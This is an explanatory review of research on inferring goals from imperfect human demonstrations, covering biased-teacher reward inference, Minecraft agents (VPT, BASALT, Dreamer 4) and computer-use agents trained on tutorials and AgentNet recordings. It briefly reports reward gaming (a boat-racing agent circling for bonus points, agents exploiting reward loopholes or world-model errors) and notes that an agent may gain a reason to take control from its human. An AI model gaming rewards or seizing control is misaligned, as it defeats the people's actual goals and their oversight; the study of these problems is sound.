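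This is the weakest premise. These points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces this behaviour might work through something like goals and a planner. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The reversed pair would still be a problem, because it is always about as complex as the reasonable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair, and that people who agree about one another's motives must already share some normative assumptions. They also point out that even after an agent has learned the worker's goal, it has a reason to take control away from her if it pursues that goal more competently than she does.

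### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to short-term temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could do more of it.

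Their system learns the planner from data. It assumes that the teacher plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the goals of some tasks are known or the teacher is close to optimal. The planner is a neural network whose structure resembles a step-by-step planning method, and which they could train to match the teacher's actions. They then searched for rewards that explained the remaining behaviour, either keeping the planner fixed or continuing to train it.

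All the teachers were simulated and moved around small grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One was optimal and five were biased (two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident). Six more were the same teachers with random errors added. The table shows the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. These percentages were averaged for this report from the paper's results for each teacher.

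| How the learner modelled the teacher | Teachers without random errors | Teachers with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal teacher | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assuming a noisy-rational teacher | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learned from tasks with known goals | 87 | 92 |
| Network, learned with no known goals, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planning calculation, with no learning of the bias | 96 | 48 |

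Learning the planner was the safest choice when the learner didn't know what kind of teacher it had. But for teachers without random errors, learning the bias was no better than assuming there was none. Shah and colleagues suggest that these teachers usually reached the best square, and that an agent could do well just by knowing where that square was. The grids were therefore a rather easy test of learning from systematically biased teachers.

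Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. The exact calculation's score of 96 in the left-hand column supports this conclusion. In the right-hand column it scored only 48, although an exact calculation that allowed for more random error might have done better.

The experiment also confirms part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the network learned with no known goals and did not start from an optimal planner, the average score fell from 86% to 3%. The network could fit the same behaviour by modelling a teacher who planned badly and wanted something quite different.

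### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A learner can also infer more about goals from a biased teacher than from a rational one. Suppose the money from a claim is worth either 3 or 15 points to the office worker, filing still takes 2 points of effort, and she makes no random errors. If she never discounted the money, she would file in both cases, and the learner could not tell which value was correct. If she discounts the money to a fifth of its value, she files only when it is worth 15. A learner that knows about her procrastination can then tell the two cases apart after one evening.

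Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations of many biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make the goal easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength and the learner modelled it correctly.

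They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who could have any one of four sets of preferences. Identifying the right set takes two bits of information, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Information gained about the preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences were. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged too. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, and say that this would need studies with real people. Such training would also spoil the demonstrations for any system that copies actions, because the system would copy mistakes such as leaving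 the road to overtake.

### How far a wrong model misleads

This depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated a biased person as noisy-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. A roughly correct model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed the person was noisy-rational.

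The procrastinating worker shows how this can help and where it can fail. If the learner knows that filing takes 2 points of effort and that β is 1, it will infer that the money is worth 0.6(1 + 4k) to her, where k is the discount rate it assumes.

| Assumed k | Inferred value of the money | Is filing worth the effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discounting) | 0.6 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | No |
| 1 (correct) | 3.0 | Yes |
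| 2 | 5.4 | Yes |

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model of the teacher can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that this can happen when actions vary continuously. For any set of recordings, there is a possible teacher who differs very little from the assumed model but whose reward the learner would get badly wrong. However, they construct this teacher by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the recordings, and few real biases would do that.

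Their more hopeful result says that, on average over possible recordings,

(error in the reward)² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the model of the teacher)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The constant c is larger when the teacher's choices respond more strongly to the reward. The result requires these responses to be well behaved; for example, if somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their tests. They report that small modelling errors also did little harm with human players of a moon-landing game.

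Chan and colleagues' more pessimistic finding is compatible with this, because the noisy-rational model of a strongly biased person has a large error. Given the true value of the money, it predicts that the worker will put off 27% of her claims, when she actually puts off 80%, a divergence of about 0.62. A model with k = 0.5 predicts 73%, with a divergence of only 0.014. Yet the table shows that even this model leads to the wrong conclusion about whether filing is worthwhile, because the bound limits the error in the reward, but a small error can still reverse a close decision.

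Hong and colleagues also assume that the recordings would identify the reward if the model were right. They measure errors in the reward itself because there is no general bound on how much harm those errors would do in an unspecified environment.

The teacher's beliefs about the robot matter as well. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) point out that most methods assume the teacher understands how the robot moves and what it can do. If she wrongly thinks the robot can't climb stairs and directs it to the ramp, a learner may infer that she dislikes stairs.

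### Teachers who act to instruct

So far the teacher has simply been doing the task, but people who know they are teaching behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people asked to teach a task changed their behaviour systematically, as the paper's model of teaching predicted. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning, which does not model teaching, learned better from these demonstrations. A demonstration may therefore teach better even if it looks like an inefficient way to do the task.

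In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerated movements can carry meaning if both the teacher and the observer understand that the teacher is trying to convey something. The office worker might hold the pointer over the date on a receipt for several seconds to show that it matters. But if she stopped only to answer a colleague, a learner that treated the pause as a signal would misinterpret it.

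Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a "literal" learner, which assumes the person is just doing the task, with a "pedagogic" one, which assumes she is teaching it. They prove that a pedagogic learner does worse when the person is just doing the task than a literal learner does when the person is teaching.

Suppose four in five workplaces accept receipts in any format and the rest require PDFs. In a workplace that accepts any format, someone who is just working submits a photograph half the time and a PDF the other half, while someone who is teaching always submits a photograph to show that PDFs aren't required. Everyone submits PDFs where they are required. The table shows how often the learner infers the rule correctly.

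| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| The person is just working | 80% | 60% |
| The person is teaching | 80% | 100% |

The literal learner always concludes that any format will do, because even after it sees a PDF, this is twice as likely as the alternative (0.8 × 0.5 against 0.2 × 1). The pedagogic learner takes every PDF as a sign that PDFs are compulsory. This is right if the person is teaching, but if she is just working, the learner mistakes her habit for a rule.

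A literal learner already makes the best use of ordinary behaviour, so looking for hidden lessons in it can only make the learner do worse. A teacher who knows the learner is literal can choose actions that suit it, so it learns at least as well from her teaching as from her ordinary behaviour. Literal reading is therefore the safer default when a system doesn't know whether a recording was meant as a lesson, though it will sometimes miss the lesson's point.

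Instruction also depends on what the teacher and the learner can perceive. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game in which they did not always see the same things. This mismatch harmed verbal teaching more than demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Narrowing the answer since 2025

Recent work mostly accepts that some assumptions are necessary and tries to find out what each one achieves. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who is still learning the task herself. They assume either that her average shortfall against a good strategy shrinks towards zero or that her behaviour settles into the noisy-rational pattern. For each case, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her goals or show that no guarantee is possible. These assumptions suit a new employee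 whose early claims are clumsy, but not the procrastinator, because her shortfall never shrinks.

Other assumptions concern the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues, under which the reward can be recovered exactly. We must already know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. In the expense example, the learner was given that putting off a claim is worth nothing, so it could measure the value of filing against zero. But it could not work out from this how much she procrastinates, so it would still need a model of the teacher. The same paper quotes a 2025 assessment that inverse reinforcement learning has had great success in predicting how vehicles will move. That is encouraging, but most adults practise driving daily, and the noisy-rational model should work best where people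 are competent.

A learner can also keep every reward that remains possible instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach to imperfect teachers, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of acting well when the data only partly determine the reward. Suppose an assistant knows only that the worker's k is between 0.5 and 2. The money is then worth between 1.8 and 5.4 to her, so once her effort is subtracted, filing a claim could leave her anywhere from 0.2 worse off to 3.4 better off. Because the possible loss is so much smaller than the possible gain, the assistant can remind her to file without knowing exactly how much she procrastinates. If k could also be zero, filing might leave her 1.4 worse off, and the assistant would have more reason to ask her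 first.

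## Minecraft: demonstrations as the specification in an open-ended world

Most of the experiments on inferring goals used small grids or short tasks. Minecraft is a much larger test. It is a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, which they dig up and turn into tools and buildings. The game generates a new landscape for each world and sets no fixed goal, so one player may dig for diamonds while another builds a castle. An agent that uses the ordinary controls sees only the screen and must choose key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second.

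In an open environment, nobody can list every situation in advance, and mistakes can do lasting harm. Minecraft meets only the first condition. A player who dies drops her belongings and reappears near where she started, and researchers can start a new world at any time. One agent practised in about 1.4 million separate games, but nobody would let an agent practise that way on real expense claims.

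### Video PreTraining: recovering the actions from video

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but like the film of somebody tying a knot, it leaves out the actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, explain how a team at OpenAI recovered them:

1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement.
2. The team used these recordings to train a model that infers the player's actions from video.
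3. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online, kept about 70,000 hours after filtering, and used the model to label them with actions.
4. The team cloned a policy from the labelled video.

The model in step 2 is called an inverse dynamics model. If o_t is the image at step t and T is the last step of the clip, it estimates

p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T)

whereas the policy has to estimate π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t), without the later images. This makes the model's job much easier. If the player's inventory is closed in one image and open in the next, she must have pressed E. To predict that key press beforehand, a policy has to guess what she wants to do.

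The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings held back from training. It could probably have been trained on far less paid play. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on its labels stopped improving once the model itself was trained on about 100 hours of recordings, which would cost about $2,000.

### What the filter removed, and who the players were

To filter the video, the team first rejected titles and descriptions with words such as "xbox 360" or "timelapse". Five online workers then sorted 8,800 images into three groups: clean images of survival mode (in which players must gather everything they use), survival mode with a logo or a presenter's face on top, and everything else. A classifier trained on these images checked the videos at three frames per second. The team kept videos that were at least 80% clean and cut out the unsuitable parts.

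This filter removes irrelevant footage but not bad play. The search terms included "minecraft survival for noobs" and "how to play minecraft for beginners", so the videos probably show both experts teaching and beginners learning. Baker and colleagues did not measure how well the players played.

The advertisement for paid players said they needed no experience of Minecraft, and the team picked the first ten at random from the applicants. Baker and colleagues nevertheless call them proficient. The players typically took 50 seconds to make a crafting table, the workbench that most tools require, and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. When they had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, they succeeded less than half the time.

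### Pauses and key combinations

Players do nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game or fetching a glass of water. Early cloned policies often spent more than 95% of their time doing nothing. One likely reason is that the screen hardly changes during a pause, so a policy that has paused once tends to predict another pause. The team removed the frames without actions from the training data. This was crude, because some pauses are useful, and in later tests it worked slightly better to remove only pauses of three frames or more.

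The team also had to stop the policy from mixing different players' intentions. Suppose half the players in some situation would move forward and attack, and the other half would move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each of the four keys separately will press each with probability one half. All 16 combinations are then equally likely, but players use only two of them, so seven times out of eight the policy does something no player would do. The drivers who passed an obstacle on different sides caused the same kind of problem. The team solved it by having the policy choose a whole combination of keys at once.

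### What the reward added

The cloned policy could cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training on 420 hours of paid players building a simple house, it made stone tools for the first time and 213 times as many crafting tables, or about 40 an hour. That is far more than a player needs, so a higher crafting rate doesn't always mean better play.

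Nobody could tell either policy what to make, so each continued as a typical player might. To train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe, the team added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 point for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron one, 8 for a diamond one, and other amounts for materials needed along the way. The agent practised in ten-minute games.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations achieved almost nothing. Cutting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacks at random half the time has about a one in a billion billion chance of producing that sequence. The best agent began reinforcement learning from the cloned policy, which had been trained further on about 3,000 hours of video from the beginnings of games. Before reinforcement learning, this policy got no further than a crafting table.

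| Success rate | Cloned policy | After reinforcement learning | Paid players with the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | None | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | None | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | None | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent also needed the demonstrations during practice. The team penalised it for moving too far from the cloned policy, and reduced the weight of this penalty by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds, to roughly 14% of its starting value. Without the penalty, the agent never got past the crafting table, probably because it lost skills it had learned from the videos before they could earn a reward.

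The demonstrations therefore gave the agent useful things to try, but the reward defined success. The team could write this reward because the game records every item a player obtains, though it does not record whether a house suits its village.

### BASALT: tasks that people had to judge

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition built around tasks of this kind. The organisers wanted an alternative to hand-written rewards because agents often find loopholes in them. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

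The four tasks were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it, and to build a new house in a village. Contestants received recorded demonstrations and a short description of each task, but no reward function.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions for building the house. The house had to match the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place, and the organisers preferred slight variations to an exact copy. The builder was not allowed to harm the village. Harm included attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens.

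All this would be hard to convey through demonstrations alone. If no player in the recordings attacks a villager, the recordings don't show whether attacking is forbidden or just a waste of time. They also have to cover enough villages to show that the right building material depends on the neighbouring houses. A learner trained only on wooden villages might build every house from wood.

Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system for players who compete in matches, turned these choices into scores. The organisers then rescaled each score x to

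(x − μ)/max(σ, 1)

where μ is the average score on that task and σ is the standard deviation. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from looking large when all the agents perform alike. A score shows how an agent compares with the others, but not how often it succeeds.

### The winning methods

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, used the demonstrations only to clone a policy for moving around. A classifier trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images recognised things such as caves and animals, and a hand-written program determined what the agent did next.

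The second-placed team, Obsidian, relied on the demonstrations alone, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning and a policy with memory. Memory helped the agent stay near the waterfall it had just made and end the task there, instead of wandering off.

NotYourRL, in third place, tried to learn a reward from ranked clips, much as T-REX does. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it used fixed rules that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward predicted these rankings more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team left it out. Shah and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have contained too little information about the task. A learned reward can predict such rankings by distinguishing a person from a clumsy agent, without capturing what makes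 a good house.

All the agents got similar scores on the house task. Even at finding caves, the best were far less reliable than people.

In 2022, 63 teams took part, and they could build on OpenAI's Video PreTraining models. The winner, GoUp, wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors, and used trained models to find animals, caves and flat ground. UniTeam, which came second, searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps at most, which should limit compounding error.

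| Score in 2022 | House | Average of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First human expert | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Second human expert | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Plain cloning, supplied by the organisers | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Among the leading teams, only GoUp approached the human experts' performance on the house-building task, and it used building instructions written by its programmers. Its success therefore provides little evidence about whether demonstrations can specify such a task. UniTeam, which relied much more on the demonstrations, scored only slightly above average.

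The organisers allowed any method, but they knew that a team could score well without following the competition's aim, so they gave separate prizes for interesting research. KAIROS won one of these in 2022 for a new method combining demonstrations with human preferences, although its average score of −0.36 was slightly below that of plain cloning. Milani and colleagues conclude that the competition achieved its main research goals, and recommend giving future contestants more varied example methods to build on.

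### How good were the demonstrations?

In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released 361 hours of demonstrations of the BASALT tasks. They describe the paid players as experienced and count 95% of the demonstrations as successful, meaning that the player ended the demonstration herself instead of dying or running out of time. By this definition, a demonstration that produced an ugly house in the middle of the road could count as a success.

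The same paper reports that no agent had matched human performance after two years of competition. These results are several years old and don't show how a current AI model would do.

### Dreamer 4: practising inside a learned model

Later work reduced the need to practise in the game. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). The agent used recorded play to learn a world model, which predicts how the screen will change after each action. It then trained inside this model with reinforcement learning. It obtained diamonds without having practised in Minecraft itself, though in fewer than 1% of attempts.

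This approach could be useful where real mistakes are permanent, because an agent can make mistakes inside a learned model without harming anyone. But the model may be wrong about situations that no player recorded, and an agent could learn to exploit those errors. Dreamer 4 also learned from rewards for obtaining items, so like Video PreTraining, it does not show that demonstrations alone can specify the goal.

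### Watch and Learn: the same method for office software

Baker and colleagues suggested that their method could also work for ordinary computer use, where tutorial videos are plentiful and recording people at work is expensive. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried this by training an inverse dynamics model to infer from two consecutive screenshots whether the user clicked, released the button, scrolled, typed, waited or moved the pointer. The model also infers where the user clicked and what they typed.

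An automated program collected the training data by browsing web pages and logging more than 600,000 actions, with the screens before and after each one. Song and colleagues then used the model to label 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications. They first filtered the videos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked one frame per second and removed talking heads, zoomed or cropped screens, and blurred transitions. Like the filter for the Minecraft videos, this one checks whether the footage is usable but not how well the person in it does the task.

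On 600 held-out actions, the model got both the type of action and its details right 91.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an earlier labelling method. If errors were independent, the labels for a ten-step recording would all be correct 42% of the time with the new model and 4% with TongUI. The figures for tutorials may be lower, because the test actions came from the same automated web browsing as the training data, whereas many tutorials show desktop programs.

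Song and colleagues labelled the same videos with both methods and trained two AI models on the results. They tested the models on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, and WindowsAgentArena, which uses Windows.

| Success rate (%) | Without the videos | Videos labelled by TongUI | Videos labelled by Watch and Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL on OSWorld | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
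| UI-TARS-1.5 on WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

The people in the videos were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the labelling. With TongUI's labels, the videos made UI-TARS worse than it had been without the videos. Learning from video can therefore add errors that the teacher didn't make, such as a label that shows her clicking the wrong button when she clicked the right one.

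### Looking up a tutorial during the task

An agent can also look for a tutorial when it needs one, without further training. For a task about raising the maximum volume in the VLC media player, Watch and Learn searches for "vlc increase max volume", retrieves 15 videos and keeps the top three that pass its filter. It then adds the labelled recordings to the agent's instructions.

On OSWorld, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 21.8% to 24.3%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5%. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so o3's gain is about nine tasks. Randomly chosen videos did not change o3's success rate.

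Showing the agent the frames alone did not help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.0% without videos, 18.4% with frames, 20.1% with frames and actions, and 22.0% when the recordings also included a reason for each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these reasons itself, so they were guesses at what the teacher was thinking. They were still useful, which suggests that a plausible explanation can partly make up for a teacher who does not explain her reasons.

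In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) filter the videos more thoroughly. Their system collects up to 50 results per search and keeps English videos shorter than ten minutes. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions to choose the ten most relevant videos. A second check uses each video's transcript and ten of its frames to remove any that don't show the right application and relevant operations.

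The system then labels the actions and discards those that seem irrelevant, such as aimless pointer movements. It splits each video into short sequences, writes an objective for each one, and rejects sequences that are incomplete or don't achieve their objective. Before each step of the task, the agent keeps following the previous sequence if it still applies, and otherwise chooses the most helpful one or none.

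Liu and colleagues report gains of 2.1 percentage points on OSWorld and 4.2 on WebArena, a set of web tasks, over strong agents without access to videos. Their method also did better than using written tutorials or video transcripts alone, so the agents learned something from the images in the videos.

Discarding aimless movements removes some of a teacher's inefficiency, but it could also remove part of the lesson, such as the office worker's pause over the date on a receipt. The system would be less likely to discard the pause if she explained aloud what she was checking, because the filter also uses the transcript.

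An outdated tutorial is harder to catch. If she had recorded one when the finance site accepted only PDFs, it would show the right site and a complete sequence of steps that achieves its objective. It could pass every check, and the agent would convert the receipt to a PDF unnecessarily.

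## AgentNet: training computer-use agents on crowd-sourced recordings

AgentNet is a collection of 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers, about 12,000 of them on Windows and about 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu Linux. The recording program they installed captured their actual clicks and key presses, whereas a model that labels tutorial videos has to guess what the teacher clicked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the University of Hong Kong, the company Moonshot AI and several other universities, describe the collection in *OpenCUA*. They used it to train a family of computer-use agents, also called OpenCUA, which operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does.

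### Who made the recordings

The team recruited 634 people. The table counts the recordings they submitted before the final check.

| Source | People | Recordings | Recordings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 173 | 10,111 | 58 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |
| Prolific, a crowd-work site | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |

Crowd workers in the usual sense therefore made only 5% of the recordings. Collecting all the recordings took six months, and annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task.

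Annotators received a list of about 200 applications and websites and chose their own tasks, with YouTube tutorials for ideas. The team asked for complex tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any shorter than five. Annotators could review and edit a recording before submitting it with a written description of the goal. Reviewers then graded each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, according to how clear, varied and complex it was. These criteria don't measure how well the annotator did the task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not have known the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut.

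AgentNet also deliberately allowed mistakes in its recordings, which earlier projects had not. An agent that never sees a mistake cannot learn to notice and repair one. The tidy laps in the racing game had the same problem.

### Compressing the actions

A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, so the team's software merges them. It keeps only the start and end of each pointer movement, joins consecutive key presses into text, and turns Ctrl and C into one "copy" command. After merging, the average task has 18.6 steps.

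The software also pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it uses the last distinct image before the pointer began to move. In an image from just before the click, the pointer would already be on the button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

Compression probably removes some of the lesson too, such as the length of the office worker's pause over the date on a receipt.

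### Writing down the missing reasons

Wang and colleagues found that agents learned very little from screens and actions alone. An agent trained on about 27,000 trajectories without written reasoning completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the field's main benchmark, which Song and colleagues also used to test Watch and Learn. Each task, such as reopening the last closed browser tab, starts from a prepared virtual machine, and a script checks the result.

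The team therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning that the annotators had left unsaid, in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screens before and after each action. If the action was wrong or unnecessary, it explains why. Otherwise it describes what changed.
2. A generator writes the reasoning for the step, using the goal, the earlier steps and the earlier reflections. It also sees the action that the person took.
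3. A summariser rewrites vague goals more precisely and scores the whole trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the goal.

Training ignores the steps that the reflector rejects. If g is the goal, h_t the recent screens and earlier actions, and r_t the written reasoning, we can write the objective as

−Σ m_t log π(r_t, a_t | g, h_t)

where m_t is 0 for a rejected step and 1 for any other. The agent does not learn to make the mistake, but the mistake stays in the history of the next step, so the agent can learn how to recover. In the expense example, the click on "Mileage" would get no weight. The click on "Back" would get full weight, with a note that the wrong form had opened.

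The reflector would probably accept the conversion to PDF, because each click does what the worker intended. The summariser might make the habit harmless by rewriting the goal as "attach the receipt as a PDF", but if the goal stayed "file the claim", the agent would learn to convert every receipt. Neither role could recover the date check unless Claude guessed that the worker had made it.

In a test with about 17,000 trajectories, replacing an earlier, shorter style with reflective reasoning raised success on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that better self-correction explains the gain, but the new reasoning was also more detailed in other ways.

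### OpenCUA's results

The finished agents did much better. Wang and colleagues tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, allowing up to 100 steps per task.

| Success rate (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 3.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 5.0 | 45.0 |

The larger agent narrowly beat Claude 4 Sonnet (41.5%), but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61.4%). Its training data included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 had produced with the help of another model, so it is weaker evidence for the value of human recordings than the 32-billion-parameter agent. That agent trained on about 38,000 human recordings, including many Ubuntu recordings that Moonshot AI has not released, together with general text and images.

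Training on more recordings improved performance, even when the recordings came from a different operating system than the one being tested. Increasing the Windows and macOS trajectories from 3,000 to 14,000 more than doubled the average score across three benchmarks, including OSWorld.

### When AgentNet made an agent worse

Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA got a very different result in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS, an open model that could already use a computer. Further training on AgentNet lowered its success rate on OSWorld from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training the same model on their own dataset, ProCUA-SFT, instead raised it to 45.0%.

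Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2.5, rather than a person, performed the tasks in ProCUA-SFT. Given a prepared desktop, it proposed a goal, along with yes-or-no conditions such as "Does the file Q3.xlsx exist on the Desktop?" For part of the dataset, the model then checked these conditions under a separate prompt and proposed another goal if any failed. It carried out the task and reported whether it had succeeded. This produced 93,000 trajectories.

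Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's poor result on a narrow range of tasks, a lack of complex work across applications, and "annotation noise" from crowd-sourcing. The report's figures allow a partial test of this explanation.

| Training | Success on OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original UI-TARS | 26.3 |
| AgentNet, about 750 training steps | 8–10 |
| ProCUA-SFT, about 700 steps, no special selection | 27.3 |
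| ProCUA-SFT, about 700 steps, selected for variety in three ways | 24.9, 25.5 and 30.9 |
| ProCUA-SFT, about 4,800 steps | 45.0 |

Both full training runs made one pass through their data, but ProCUA-SFT has about seven times as many recorded actions as AgentNet, so its run was longer. The best results differ by 35 points. At roughly equal training length, ProCUA-SFT already led by about half of that (27.3 − 10.0 = 17.3), which must be due to differences between the datasets. The rest of the gap appeared only with longer training on ProCUA-SFT (45.0 − 27.3 = 17.7).

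Tasks that span several applications don't explain it well. Of the 34,854 machine trajectories that Jung and colleagues profiled, 73.9% used a single application. Wang and colleagues report that 30.6% of AgentNet tasks needed more than one application or website, so about 69% did not. The two teams counted differently, but the figures give no sign that AgentNet has much less work across applications. The machine trajectories were longer, at about 30 steps on average.

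Variety probably matters somewhat. Selecting trajectories evenly across combinations of applications raised the score from 27.3% to 30.9%, while the other two selections lowered it. But in three tests of the same 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent, scores ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%, so the 3.6-point gain could be partly luck. Training on even the worst selection led to a far higher score than training on AgentNet.

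Jung and colleagues did not count the annotation mistakes in AgentNet or test what happens without them. Their own data must also contain mistakes, since Kimi-K2.5 judged whether its own attempts succeeded.

### Other possible causes

The first point on ProCUA-SFT's training curve is 11.7%, also far below the original 26.3%. Switching UI-TARS to a new format may therefore have disrupted it at first, regardless of who made the recordings. ProCUA-SFT reproduces the exact layout of screenshots and text that the agent receives when carrying out tasks, which should help it recover. The team doesn't report how it laid out the AgentNet examples or whether it kept their written reasoning. Omitting the reasoning could matter a great deal, given how badly Wang and colleagues' agent did without it.

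A score of 8% to 10% is also hard to interpret, because an agent that gave up on every task would score about 8%. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, and an agent passes one of these if it declares failure at any point (He, Jin and Liu, 2025, *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*). Separate results for the possible and impossible tasks would show whether UI-TARS had picked up bad habits from people or had mostly stopped working.

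ProCUA-SFT also resembles OSWorld more closely than AgentNet does. Some of its desktops come from OSWorld's starting configurations, and nearly half of its labelled trajectories use LibreOffice, which features heavily in OSWorld. Jung and colleagues list this similarity among the likely reasons for their better score. Wang and colleagues removed tasks that overlapped with OSWorld, and more than three quarters of their public recordings come from Windows or macOS.

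ProCUA-SFT still has some human influence, since its goals imitate the style of AgentNet's instructions. Moonshot AI, which made Kimi-K2.5, also recorded the Ubuntu part of AgentNet. If the company trained Kimi-K2.5 on those recordings, some of the annotators' knowledge reached ProCUA-SFT through that model.

ProCUA-SFT was much better training data for this model and benchmark, at least as NVIDIA used the two datasets, but the comparison does not show that human mistakes caused the difference.

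### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fairer test would have people and a model do the same tasks on the same desktops, then train copies of one agent on four versions of the results.

| Version | Who did the task | Mistakes | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | Left in | A model writes it afterwards |
| B | People | An expert redoes the faulty parts | A model writes it afterwards |
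| C | A model | Left in | The same writing model adds it afterwards |
| D | A model | Left in | The acting model's own |

The difference between A and B would measure the harm from human mistakes. Comparing A with C would show whether people or the model were better teachers overall, and comparing C with D would show how much is lost by reconstructing the reasons later. All four versions would need the same format, number of actions and length of training. The researchers should also train each version several times and test it on applications that do not appear in OSWorld.

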